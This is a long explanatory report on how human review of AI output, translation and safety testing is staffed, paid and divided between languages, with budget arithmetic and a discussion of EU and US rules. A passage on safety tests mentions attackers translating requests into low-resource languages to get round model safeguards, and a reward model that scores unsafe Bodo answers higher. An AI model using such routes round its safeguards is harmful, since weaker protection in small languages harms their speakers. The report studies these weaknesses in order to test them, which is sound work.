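Figures for people who check AI training data are much less complete than those for moderators. The Twitter study was well funded and covered widely spoken languages, but Tonneau and colleagues employed only 36 annotators, three for each of eight languages and for each of four English-speaking countries, at $5 to $24 an hour. Each annotator labelled about 45,000 posts, which takes 450 hours at 100 posts an hour.

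Other projects have spread the work more widely. About 3,000 people, mostly volunteers, contributed to Aya, a collection of prompts and answers in 65 languages that the AI company Cohere's research lab released in 2024. Such totals are a poor guide to the number of contributors in any single language, because contributors are never spread evenly. FLORES-200, a translation test that Meta released in 2022, relied on paid professionals. Separate reviewers scored the translations, and those that fell short went back for another round of correction. This requires two independent groups of qualified people in every language, which is difficult where even one group is hard to assemble.

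Volunteers can also replace paid reviewers on social media. X lets users write notes under misleading posts, and other users vote on which notes appear. The Danish fact-checkers TjekDet found that the vast majority of notes marking content as misleading never became visible, according to the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy. This system is likely to work worst in small languages, where fewer people can vote.

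Wikipedia depends almost entirely on volunteers, and in its small editions machine translation can increase the volume of text without increasing the number of reviewers. Anyone can add an article to an edition, even without knowing the language. Kenneth Wehr, who looked after the Greenlandic edition more or less alone, found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written most of it, increasingly with machine translation. Wehr asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed in 2025.

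Someone who can't read a language may need only a few minutes to produce ten machine-translated articles in it. If ten arrive every day and each takes half an hour to read and repair, a single fluent editor would have to do five hours of unpaid work a day to keep up.

Wikipedia's translation tool, Content Translation, is meant to prevent this. It gives the user a machine-translated draft, measures how much of it they change, and blocks publication if too much remains unedited. The limit can be stricter in some languages than in others, which makes sense because the quality of the drafts varies.

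But the tool counts edits, not errors, so it has the same weakness as HTER. A good draft may need hardly any changes, so the limit can push a careful editor to make pointless ones. Someone who doesn't know the language can satisfy it by changing words at random. The limit also doesn't stop people from pasting in text they translated elsewhere.

Closing editions or banning machine translation would also do harm. A small community may have only two or three people who write regularly, and a usable draft lets them produce more in the same time, as it did for the Hindi translators. More articles also give readers a reason to use the language online and add to the text that later AI systems learn from. Bad articles end up in the same training data, so more articles help only if fluent people write them.

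An edition could therefore allow machine drafts only from editors known to be fluent in its language. That would keep most of the benefit and stop most of the nonsense, but a fluent volunteer would still have to assess newcomers.

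## How a fixed review budget divides between languages

An organisation with more AI output than its reviewers can check has to choose which items they read. Giving every item the same number of minutes seems fair, but it does least for readers of a language that is slow to check. An invented example shows by how much:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong before checking | 5% (450 items) | 20% (200 items) |
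| Minutes to check an item | 1 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |

Checking everything once would take 9,000 + (1,000 × 4) = 13,000 minutes, and the organisation has 3,000 available. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose reviewers pick items at random, correct every error they notice and add none of their own.

### Four ways to spend 3,000 minutes

The number of errors corrected in each language is:

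errors corrected = items checked × share wrong × detection rate

With **equal minutes per item**, each language gets 0.3 minutes for every item it has among the 10,000. Language A gets 2,700 minutes, enough to check 2,700 items (30%), and B gets 300 minutes, enough to check 75 (7.5%). Reviewers correct 2,700 × 5% × 80% = 108 errors in A and 75 × 20% × 60% = 9 in B.

If reviewers check the same share of each language, the budget covers 3,000 ÷ 13,000 = 23% of the items in each, or 2,077 in A and 231 in B. They correct 83 errors in A and 28 in B.

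Reviewing A corrects 5% × 80% ÷ 1 = 0.04 errors per minute, and reviewing B corrects 20% × 60% ÷ 4 = 0.03. To correct the most errors, reviewers therefore spend all their time on A, where they check 3,000 items and correct 120 errors.

**Everything on B.** Reviewers check 750 items and correct 90 errors.

| Rule | Errors corrected | Still wrong in A | Still wrong in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal minutes per item | 117 | 3.8% | 19.1% |
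| Equal shares checked | 111 | 4.1% | 17.2% |
| Most errors per minute | 120 | 3.7% | 20.0% |
| Everything on B | 90 | 5.0% | 11.0% |

Giving every item the same review time in both languages leaves B's readers barely better off than no checking would. But even if B gets the whole budget, its error rate stays more than twice A's.

The total number of errors changes much less than their distribution. Moving the whole budget from A to B raises the number of wrong items from 530 to 560, about 6%, but nearly halves the error rate in B. With these numbers, efficiency is a weak argument for ignoring B.

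The result is also sensitive to these estimates. If an item in B took three minutes instead of four, or if B's reviewers caught 80% of errors, the two languages would tie at 0.04 errors per minute. Sarti and colleagues note that editing speed varied a lot from person to person in earlier post-editing studies, so an organisation that timed only two or three reviewers could easily spend its whole budget on the wrong language.

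Part of the problem is that the reviewers pick items at random. Suppose software can find the quarter of each language's items that are most likely to be wrong, and that the error rate among these is twice the language's average (10% in A and 40% in B). Checking them corrects 0.08 errors per minute in A and 0.06 in B, while checking the rest of A corrects less than 0.03. The best plan is to check all 2,250 suspect items in A and spend the remaining 750 minutes on suspect items in B. This corrects 225 errors and leaves 3.0% of items wrong in A and 15.5% in B, so both languages do better than under equal shares. But this plan only works if the software is about equally good in both languages, and quality estimation has often been weakest in the languages where reviewers need it most.

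### Arguments for and against each rule

The argument for preventing as many errors as possible is that a wrong answer harms whoever reads it, and that harm should count equally in every language. The objection is that this leaves readers of language B with no protection, because their language is expensive to check.

The total also depends on what the organisation counts. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, measured how well language technology serves the world with an adjustable weight:

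weight of a language ∝ (number of speakers)^τ

When τ is 1, every speaker counts equally, and the languages most worth improving were large ones such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. At a middle value, they were languages like Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. When τ is 0, every language counts equally, and at values near 0 the languages most worth improving were very small ones such as Warlpiri and North Sámi.

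The same weights apply to the review budget, with items in place of speakers. Spending the whole budget on A lowers A's error rate by 1.3 points, while spending it on B lowers B's by 9 points. B is therefore the better choice unless A's weight is at least 6.75 times B's. A has nine times as many items, so it is the better choice when τ is 1. Lowering τ gives small languages more weight, and B becomes the better choice once τ falls below about 0.87.

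Researchers often give languages with few speakers much more weight than their share of speakers, without saying so. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, found that people commonly choose between language models by comparing the models' average accuracy across languages. That average counts every language equally, which amounts to setting τ at 0.

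Equal protection is harder to define, since it could mean equal review time, equal shares of output checked or equal error rates after review. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that equal resources are enough. Its example is a phone keyboard that predicts the next word less accurately in African-American English. Developers could improve accuracy for that variety at the expense of others, but its speakers might find the new suggestions either helpful or stereotyping and insulting. Equal review time has a similar weakness, because a minute of review achieves less in language B.

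Equal error rates would match what people tend to see as fair. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which equality of outcome significantly predicted whether participants judged a division fair. But 3,000 minutes can't produce equal error rates here without making A worse, which would help nobody. Choudhury and Deshpande raise a similar concern that requiring equal accuracy across languages may mean choosing a language model that is worse overall.

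They prefer the philosopher John Rawls's principle of doing as well as possible for whoever is worst off, which in the example means spending everything on B. They also show that someone who doesn't know how much weight each language deserves, and wants to guard against the least favourable weights, would make the same choice. But the principle applies however little the money would achieve. If B's reviewers caught only 10% of errors, spending everything on B would correct 15 errors, while spending it on A would correct 120, and the principle would still favour B.

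### A minimum standard before release

An organisation could instead refuse to publish in any language where more than, say, 5% of items are wrong. Language A meets that standard without review, but language B fails it even after reviewers read every item once, because they miss 40% of the 200 errors and leave 8% of items wrong.

Getting B's error rate down to 5% means correcting another 30 of the remaining 80 errors. If a second reviewer also catches 60%, they would have to recheck 625 items, adding 2,500 minutes to the first 4,000. The actual time would probably be higher, since the errors one reviewer misses tend to be the hard ones.

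With only 3,000 minutes, the organisation could check 375 of B's items twice and publish only those, with about 3.2% wrong. Readers would see fewer errors but would not get the other 625 items. Some readers will then ask a chatbot whose answers nobody has checked, or struggle through a version in a language they read less well. Going without an item is probably worse than having one with a one-in-five chance of an error if it is a bus timetable, but probably better if it gives a drug dose.

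Severity therefore matters more than the choice of a general rule. If an error in B does just over a third more harm on average than one in A, even the errors-per-minute rule favors B once errors are weighted by harm, because 0.03 × 1.34 is more than 0.04. Severity also varies within a language. Suppose 100 of B's items are dosage instructions. Checking them all twice takes 800 minutes and cuts the number of wrong items from 20 to about 3. The remaining 2,200 minutes correct 88 errors in A. The total is about 105 errors corrected instead of 120, which seems a small loss in exchange for reliable dosage instructions. A strict standard for dangerous material, with the rest of the budget spent where it corrects the most errors, is easier to defend than any of the four rules applied to everything.

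### Estimating error rates instead of correcting errors

A safety team may only want to know how often a system is wrong. It then needs a sample from each language, and statisticians have a standard formula for dividing a sample between groups that cost different amounts to survey. As SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives it:

sample size ∝ number of items × standard deviation ÷ √(cost per item)

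The standard deviation measures how much items vary. For items that are either right or wrong, it is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share that are wrong. That gives 0.22 for A and 0.40 for B. If every item costs the same, the last term drops out and the result is called Neyman allocation. Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, counts it among the major advances in sampling theory.

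In the example, the formula gives A a weight of 9,000 × 0.218 ÷ √1 = 1,961 and B a weight of 1,000 × 0.40 ÷ √4 = 200. A team with 500 minutes would sample about 355 items from A and 36 from B. That division gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate, but with 36 items the team can estimate B's own rate only to within 13 percentage points.

To learn each language's rate, the team has to set a margin of error for each one. At the usual 95% confidence level:

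items needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

For a margin of 5 points, A needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0025 = 73 items, which take 73 minutes. B needs 3.84 × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.0025 = 246 items, which take 984 minutes. Because 246 is a large share of B's 1,000 items, a standard correction lowers it to 198, or about 790 minutes. Without the correction, B takes over 13 times as long as A, because each item takes four minutes instead of one and an error rate near 20% needs a larger sample than one near 5%.

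The size of that gap depends on the margin. A five-point margin is very loose for A, whose rate could then be anywhere from about 0% to 10%. To estimate each rate to within a quarter of its value, the team needs 1,168 minutes for A and still needs 984 for B. A team that only wants to know whether either language has a serious problem can use the five-point margin.

Neither calculation allows for errors that reviewers miss. If B's reviewers caught 60% of errors and A's caught 80%, they would find errors in about 12% of B's items instead of 20%, and in 4% of A's instead of 5%. The 15-point gap between the languages would look like 8 points, and a larger sample would only make the wrong figure more precise. The team needs planted errors or a second reviewer to correct for this.

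If reviewers fix the errors they find while sampling, the organisation gives up surprisingly few corrections to get the estimates. In the 1,057 minutes that the two samples take, reviewers would correct about 32 errors, compared with 42 if they spent all that time on A. The organisation makes about ten fewer corrections but learns whether its assumptions about B were roughly right.

### What human review costs in eight languages

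Tonneau and colleagues provide real numbers for a similar problem in their Twitter study, though they cover hate speech in people's posts, not errors in AI output. They assume the same reading speed for every language, so costs vary only with wages, the amount of hate speech and the quality of the software.

The researchers drew a random sample of 30,000 tweets in each language. At their assumed 100 tweets an hour, with three people reading each tweet, one sample takes 900 hours. Dividing those hours by the number of hateful tweets gives the cost of finding one by reading at random:

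| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Reviewer hours per hateful tweet | Hourly wage | Cost per hateful tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 151 | 6.0 | $5.88 | $35 |
| Arabic | 76 | 11.8 | $4.53 | $54 |
| French | 181 | 5.0 | $15.67 | $78 |
| Spanish | 97 | 9.3 | $10.94 | $102 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24.3 | $6.96 | $169 |
| German | 74 | 12.2 | $15.15 | $184 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 28.1 | $9.60 | $270 |
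| English | 58 | 15.5 | $20.00 | $310 |

The lower counts are rough, and Portuguese could easily be off by a third. Still, the ranking by money differs from the ranking by time. Arabic and German take almost the same number of hours, but German costs more than three times as much. A platform would start with French to find the most hateful tweets per hour, or with Turkish to find the most per dollar.

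No platform has its moderators read posts at random, and using software to choose the posts changes the order of the languages again. Tonneau and colleagues scored how well the best available software ranked hateful tweets ahead of others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.31 in French but only 0.02 in Turkish, so Turkish is no longer cheap to review when software chooses the tweets. Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets would cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue. English accounts for only 1.3 percentage points of that, and the researchers attribute the high total mainly to Arabic and Turkish, where detection is hardest. A platform that spent its budget where software made hateful tweets cheapest to find would neglect the languages in which the software works worst.

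The cost of review depends on the goal as much as on the language. Finding 80% of hateful tweets, however few people saw them, would cost 16.6% of revenue, about twice as much as preventing 80% of exposure to them. Two thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, so moderators can skip many of them with little effect on what users see. (German was an exception, where preventing exposure would cost more, though the estimate is imprecise.) An organisation that publishes AI-written articles could save money by checking the most-read ones first. This doesn't work for private chatbot answers, which usually have one reader each.

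### Pay per word and pay per hour

All these budgets assume that the organisation pays reviewers by the hour. If it pays a flat rate per item or per word, checking B costs it no more than checking A. At 50 cents an item, a reviewer in A earns $30 an hour and a reviewer in B earns $7.50, so the reviewer in B bears the extra cost. A reviewer who speeds up to earn more will probably miss more errors, which then reach readers.

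Translation agencies commonly pay for post-editing by the source word. In *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) asked freelancers in Belgium how agencies paid them for this work. Of the 79 arrangements the freelancers described, 63 paid by the source word and 9 by the hour. Yet 59 of the 81 who named the best method chose hourly pay. Only 21% were satisfied with their income from post-editing for agencies, the lowest satisfaction rate in the survey. A companion article that adds Swiss data, *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), reports that the main reason for preferring hourly pay is that it allows for the quality of the machine's draft.

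The Belgian agencies paid about 40% less per word for post-editing than for translation, and usually took further discounts for text that resembled earlier work. A 40% cut leaves hourly income unchanged only if the draft saves 40% of the time. Google's drafts saved the translators in DivEMT about 59% of their time in Dutch, 39% in Ukrainian and 30% in Vietnamese. If they had taken the Belgian cut, their hourly income would have risen by 46% in Dutch, stayed about level in Ukrainian and fallen by 14% in Vietnamese. This is only an illustration, since the rates and the speeds come from different people. The Belgian survey mostly covers Dutch, French and English, so it can't show what agencies pay for smaller languages.

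Some pay cuts are much deeper. In FT中文网's *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, says one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same. In the English–Czech experiment with 13 translation systems, professionals were not clearly faster with a machine draft than without one, though the experiment used news texts and older systems.

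Hourly pay is workable in some markets. Swiss freelancers who post-edited directly for clients charged by the hour in 44 of 62 cases. But Girletti and Lefer also cite British agencies that consider hourly rates one of the least useful methods, and a translator who objects that they are hard to estimate in advance and can penalise people who work fast. A compromise is to set a separate rate for each language:

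rate per word = fair hourly wage ÷ words checked per hour

At a wage of $30 an hour, the same calculation gives a cost per item of 50 cents in language A and $2 in language B. The organisation then pays the real cost of checking B, and may check less of it as a result.

Companies often pay by the hour for AI training work, which includes grading models' answers, but rates vary widely. Outlier offers up to $7.50 an hour for Telugu in India (*Fluent in Telugu?*) and up to $11 for Malay in Malaysia (*Fluent in Malay?*). It pays $25 on average for English work in the United States. If A's reviewers earned $25 an hour and B's earned $7.50, correcting an error would cost about $10.40 in A and $4.20 in B. Under the rule of correcting the most errors, the whole budget would then go to B, even though B's reviewers take longer per error.

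An hourly rate can also leave out much of the work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker who spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened, and reports that many remote workers in Europe and the US are not paid for training, meetings and breaks. Reviewers in a language with difficult dialects or spelling may need more training, and so work more unpaid hours.

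Poor pay eventually affects how much checking anyone can buy. In *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) asked 197 translators whether AI tools were making them think of leaving the profession, and 29.4% said yes. Nearly all of them worked between English and French, where an agency can usually find a replacement. But in a language with four reviewers, one departure removes a quarter of the available hours.

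## Human review in law, AI training and safety testing

Most schemes for human review make no allowance for how long checking takes in different languages. The European Union's AI Act doesn't mention language in its article on human oversight, and an American rule on machine translation in health care requires the same review in every language. Developers rely on people's judgements to train and test their models, but little of this work is done in languages other than English. The American rule gives speakers of small languages the most protection, because it requires a qualified reviewer, makes the health provider pay, and doesn't let the provider avoid the cost by refusing to translate.

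### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Most chatbots and translation programs fall outside it unless someone uses them for one of these purposes. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, overrule it, stop the system, and monitor it to detect and address anomalies. They must also be able to stay aware of people's tendency to over-rely on automatic output.

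Suppose a company uses one system to rank job applications in German and Estonian, and its only overseer reads German. This person can stop the system in either language, but can't tell whether it has misread the qualifications in an Estonian application. It is unclear whether this breaks the law. Oversight must suit the "context of use", and a regulator could reasonably count the applications' language as part of that context. The company could answer that overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

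Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises a separate provision that requires organisations using such a system to appoint overseers with competence, training and authority. The organisations presumably pay for the overseers they appoint. Article 14 makes no exception for languages in which no competent overseer is available. But it doesn't oblige anyone to offer a system in Estonian, so the company could comply by withdrawing it in that language.

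In one case the law does specify a number of reviewers. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. Confirming a face takes little knowledge of a language. For text, two editors like those in QE4PE, working independently, would still catch only about 60% of the planted errors, compared with 44% for one. The organisation would pay for two reviews, and in a small language it may not find a second reviewer.

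None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines first. The people writing those documents can therefore still state whether an overseer must be able to read the output.

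### Machine translation in American health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes. Under the rule that implements it, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, if a health provider uses machine translation for important text, "the translation must be reviewed by a qualified human translator". Text counts as important if it is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original is complex, technical or non-literal. This clearly covers consent forms but probably not parking notices.

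Language help must be free for the patient, so the provider bears the cost. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a December letter from the US health department's Office for Civil Rights, explains who counts as qualified to give that help. Translators must have shown that they can write and understand both languages, and must be able to handle any specialised terms. An employee's own claim to be fluent is not enough. This safeguard is sensible for Spanish, but a small language may have no test for translators to take.

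The letter lets an ambulance crew use machine translation at once if it has no other way to talk to a patient, provided that a qualified translator checks the translation "as soon as practicable". Where the rule doesn't require review, providers should warn patients that the text may contain errors. Neither the rule nor the letter makes a general exception for a language with no qualified translator.

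When the department set out an earlier version of the requirement in 2016, it warned that machine translation programs could be highly unreliable "for certain languages", according to Slator, a translation trade publication. Today's rule distinguishes between kinds of text but treats all languages alike, although correcting a translation takes longer in some languages than in others. At the DivEMT translators' median speeds with Google's drafts, a 500-word leaflet takes 17 minutes to correct in Dutch and 41 in Ukrainian.

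The number of readers can affect the cost per reader much more than the speed of checking does. At a hypothetical $60 an hour, correcting the Ukrainian leaflet costs $41, which is less than a cent per patient if 5,000 read it but $3.40 if only 12 do. A letter about one patient's treatment has one reader in any language, so the extra cost of slower checking can't be spread over more readers.

The rule specifies who must review a translation, but not how long the review should take or how many errors it should catch. A hospital whose reviewers were as qualified as the QE4PE editors would comply with the rule but could still give patients a translation with a "not" missing.

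The review requirement was still in force in July 2026. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, reports that a federal court struck down other parts of the Section 1557 rule in October 2025, but those parts concerned gender identity.

Federal policy elsewhere has moved away from human review. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States by executive order. The Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), a memo to all federal agencies, then encouraged them to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation", and to offer services only in English where the law allows. Under the memo, agencies should translate "mission critical" information accurately, but a person doesn't have to check it. FedScoop points out that the memo doesn't define responsible use. The government's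 guide to translation technology still recommends involving a human translator, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025).

The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* explains that the memo applies only to federal agencies and doesn't change the duties of organisations that receive federal money. A hospital must therefore still have a translated consent form checked, but the memo doesn't stop a federal tax office from sending out an unchecked translation of a letter about a debt.

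In July 2026, however, patients lost one legal argument when the health department removed "disparate impact" from its regulations under Title VI, an older civil rights law. Those regulations had also prohibited practices that had a discriminatory effect, even if the discrimination was unintentional. The change, which LeadingAge describes, leaves the translation requirement in place, but how well it protects patients now depends more on the department's enforcement.

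### How ratings and corrections train a model

Reviewers normally see a model's output after training has finished. Other people have usually judged the model's answers before then, and their work affects how many errors remain for reviewers to find.

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then show people two or more answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these choices train a second program called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

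chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that A is preferred is 50%, and if A leads by 2 points, it is 88%. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Another method, direct preference optimization, trains the main model on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers without using a reward model.

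Developers can use corrections in the same way, treating the corrected text as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one. *CAPO* (2025) describes doing this with edits from DivEMT and another post-editing collection, using 100 examples for each of eight language pairs. When a Ukrainian translator fixes a bad sentence, the correction can thus help train a later model without taking more of reviewers' time. But if the translator overlooks an error, it appears in both the preferred and the rejected text, so the pair doesn't train the model to avoid it.

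Poor ratings are harder to compensate for when raters are scarce. Suppose a careful rater picks the better of two answers 90% of the time, while others manage only 70%, perhaps because they are tired or don't know the subject. It takes a majority vote of nine weaker raters to match the careful one, and they must make their mistakes independently. A developer can arrange this in English, but it is much harder in a language like Maasai, where even four annotators are hard to find.

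Without enough ratings in a language, a reward model has to apply what it learned in others, which can fail badly. *Relic* (2025) gives an example in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India. The researchers translated a harmful request, with safe and unsafe answers, from English into Hindi and Bodo, then scored the answers in all three languages with a safety reward model. The model scored the unsafe answers higher than the safe ones in Bodo, but not in English or Hindi. Training a chatbot on the Bodo scores would push it towards unsafe answers. This is one example with a fairly small model, so it shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

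A cheaper approach is to translate existing ratings. In *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), researchers used a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 English examples, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, into Swahili, Bengali and three other languages. Translation can preserve the judgement that one answer is more helpful than another, but it can't teach the model much about natural Swahili, because the same program wrote both translations and will tend to make the same mistakes in each. Reviewers would still have to correct the awkward wording.

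### Collecting feedback in Icelandic and French

In Iceland, volunteers gave feedback to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. When the model came out in 2023, it wrote better Icelandic than its predecessor. It gave Donald Duck's Icelandic name, Andrés Önd, where the older model gave the English one. But it still made grammatical errors, used wording that sounded translated and got facts about Icelandic culture wrong. According to OpenAI, Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, head of the language technology company Miðeind, assembled 40 volunteers. For each prompt, the model produced four answers and a volunteer chose the best. The volunteer then improved that answer, according to Nextatlas' *GPT 4 for Icelandic Language*, and the result went back into training.

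Choosing the best of four answers gives three comparisons, since the winner beats each of the others. The improved version adds information that a choice alone can't provide. If all four answers contain the same grammatical error, for example, the improved version can correct it.

It is hard to say how much the volunteers achieved. Strong translation systems from several developers now score about as well in Icelandic as in Russian, so most of the progress since 2023 probably has other causes.

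The French government collects feedback on a much larger scale. Anyone can put a question to its website compar:IA, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. People had left about 208,000 reactions by July 2026, of which 137,293 were clear votes in French conversations, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). The government publishes the data for others to use. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that such ratings are scarce, and mostly not public, for many languages other than English.

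A site like this depends on a large public. France has about 68 million people and Iceland about 0.4 million, so at the same rate per resident an Icelandic version would have collected around 800 clear votes. With more than 100 models, as in France, that would be too few votes to compare most of them. Developers also learn less from votes than from corrections. Voters needn't give a reason, and they may prefer an answer just because it is longer or more neatly formatted, an effect that *What Wins a Vote?* sets out to measure.

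Little is publicly known about how many ratings the leading laboratories collect in each language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says that safety training rarely happens in languages other than English, and then only in a few that have plenty of data. The Forum has no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

Still, models can transfer a lot of what they learn from one language to another. Claude Fable 5.2 does nearly as well on exams in Yoruba as in English, and Anthropic probably didn't achieve this by collecting as many ratings in Yoruba. Knowledge of school subjects seems to transfer well. Natural wording, local facts and a sense of what is offensive probably transfer less well, so a small number of ratings may be most useful in those areas.

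### Safety tests and the people who grade them

The statement about safety training appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a non-binding brief from July 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In these evaluations, a person has to judge whether an answer would help someone cause serious harm beyond what they could cause by other means, such as searching the web in their own language.

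The Forum accepts that no one can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, and suggests tiers:

| Tier | Languages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-priority languages | Full capability |
| 2 | Additional languages | Basic capability |
| 3 | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor and targeted research |

Developers would choose the first-tier languages by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. The brief names no languages for any tier and doesn't define the minimum floor.

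The Forum reports that safeguards tend to be weaker in low-resource languages, so testing those languages least is a problem. Attackers can use a translation program to write in a language they don't speak. The Forum therefore wants tests of whether people can get round a model's safeguards to cover more languages. That is a good reason to separate the two kinds of test. A developer could use hundreds of languages to check whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and far fewer to study how much its answers would help an attacker.

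The Forum says developers should validate LLM judges separately for each language and cultural context before relying on them. It also calls for results to be broken down by language and type of harm instead of given as a single average, and for disclosure of how much the human raters disagreed.

The Forum doesn't estimate how much work this would take. At 67 hours per 1,000 labelled answers, validating a judge on 1,000 answers in each of 50 languages would take more than 3,300 hours, even with one person per answer. Weapons questions would probably take longer.

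Safety tests also need people who are harder to find. The Forum wants native fluency combined with expertise in the relevant science or in computer security. Export controls may limit who can see the material, and every extra translator adds a risk of leaks. As a rough illustration with invented proportions, if one Icelander in 10,000 had the right training in biology and one in ten of those were willing and able to get clearance, about four people would qualify.

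Two people could share the work instead. A biologist could read an English translation of the answer while an Icelandic speaker checks that the translation is faithful. This should work better for weapons instructions than for insults, because a list of chemicals and temperatures can be translated fairly accurately. Both people would still need permission to see the material, and the Icelandic speaker would need to know the technical terms.

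The brief doesn't say who should pay. It calls for investment in training more people with this mix of skills and suggests that publicly funded AI safety institutes bring the experts together, so taxpayers might cover part of the cost.

### The New Delhi commitments

At a summit in India in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Indian firms such as Sarvam and BharatGen signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, as Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reports. Under one of the two commitments, companies and governments are to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing in under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

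Fortune (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. In *The Big Picture*, the Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, an international agreement on advanced AI. None of these accounts mentions a number of languages, a budget or a minimum number of reviewers, so a company could probably claim success after publishing one new test in Hindi.

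Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitments but fear a "box-checking exercise". They want local experts to help design the tests as well as carry them out, independent evaluators, and regular publication of detailed results. They argue that a health test translated from English may leave out questions that Indian users ask, such as those about tuberculosis, which is common in India but much rarer in the West. They point to Samiksha as a better model. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed this set of tests with Indian community health workers, who supplied the terms that people use and described how long they like answers to be.

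### What happens when nobody can meet a rule

Under a uniform rule, a hospital manager can understand what is required, an inspector can ask for the reviewer's name and qualifications, and a patient who speaks a language with few speakers has the same claim to review as one who speaks Spanish. A law that required less review where review was expensive would offer the least protection in the languages where machine translation is probably worst.

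An organisation that can't comply, or finds compliance too expensive, may turn to nominal review, in which someone signs off text they have barely read. Records of hours and signatures won't necessarily show this. In the translation agency's logs, even the implausibly fast Polish job was recorded as ordinary post-editing.

The organisation may instead withdraw the service. Governments consider this too. The Justice Department memo tells the department to plan how to phase out "unnecessary multilingual offerings". Services in small languages are easier to justify cutting because they cost more per reader. KFF Health News' *Non-English Speakers Face Health Setback If Trump Loosens Language Rules* describes a 2019 proposal to drop certain notices about language help. The government complained that, in some states, every enrollee got a notice in a language that only a few dozen people in the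 area spoke.

The health rule does more than Article 14 of the AI Act to prevent languages from being dropped. Health providers must take "reasonable steps" to give each eligible patient meaningful access, so a hospital can't simply stop translating into languages that are slow to check. The AI Act only regulates systems that companies choose to offer. Strict review requirements are therefore safer for speakers of small languages when providers also have a duty to serve those speakers. A hospital still can't provide a translator where none exists, and it's debatable how far "reasonable steps" requires it to search.

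### Time allowances, release conditions and funding

Giving reviewers more time in languages that need it is a cheap way to partly address some of these problems. The table applies this to DivEMT's median speeds with Google's drafts. A flat allowance of 55 minutes per 1,000 English words for every language would add up to about the same total time as giving each language the time it took.

| English into | Minutes per 1,000 words | Compared with a flat 55 minutes |
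|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 35 | 20 to spare |
| Turkish | 39 | 16 to spare |
| Arabic | 46 | 9 to spare |
| Italian | 54 | 1 to spare |
| Vietnamese | 77 | 22 short |
| Ukrainian | 81 | 26 short |

Under the flat time allowance, a Ukrainian reviewer working at the median speed would get through about two thirds of the text. To finish it, the reviewer would have to hurry.

These figures are too old, and based on too few translators, to copy into a contract. An organisation could time its own reviewers instead, but if reviewers in one language are fast because they miss most of the errors, it will use their timings to justify a short allowance and make the problem permanent. Planting a few errors in each batch would reveal this. However, extra time has not been shown to raise the detection rate.

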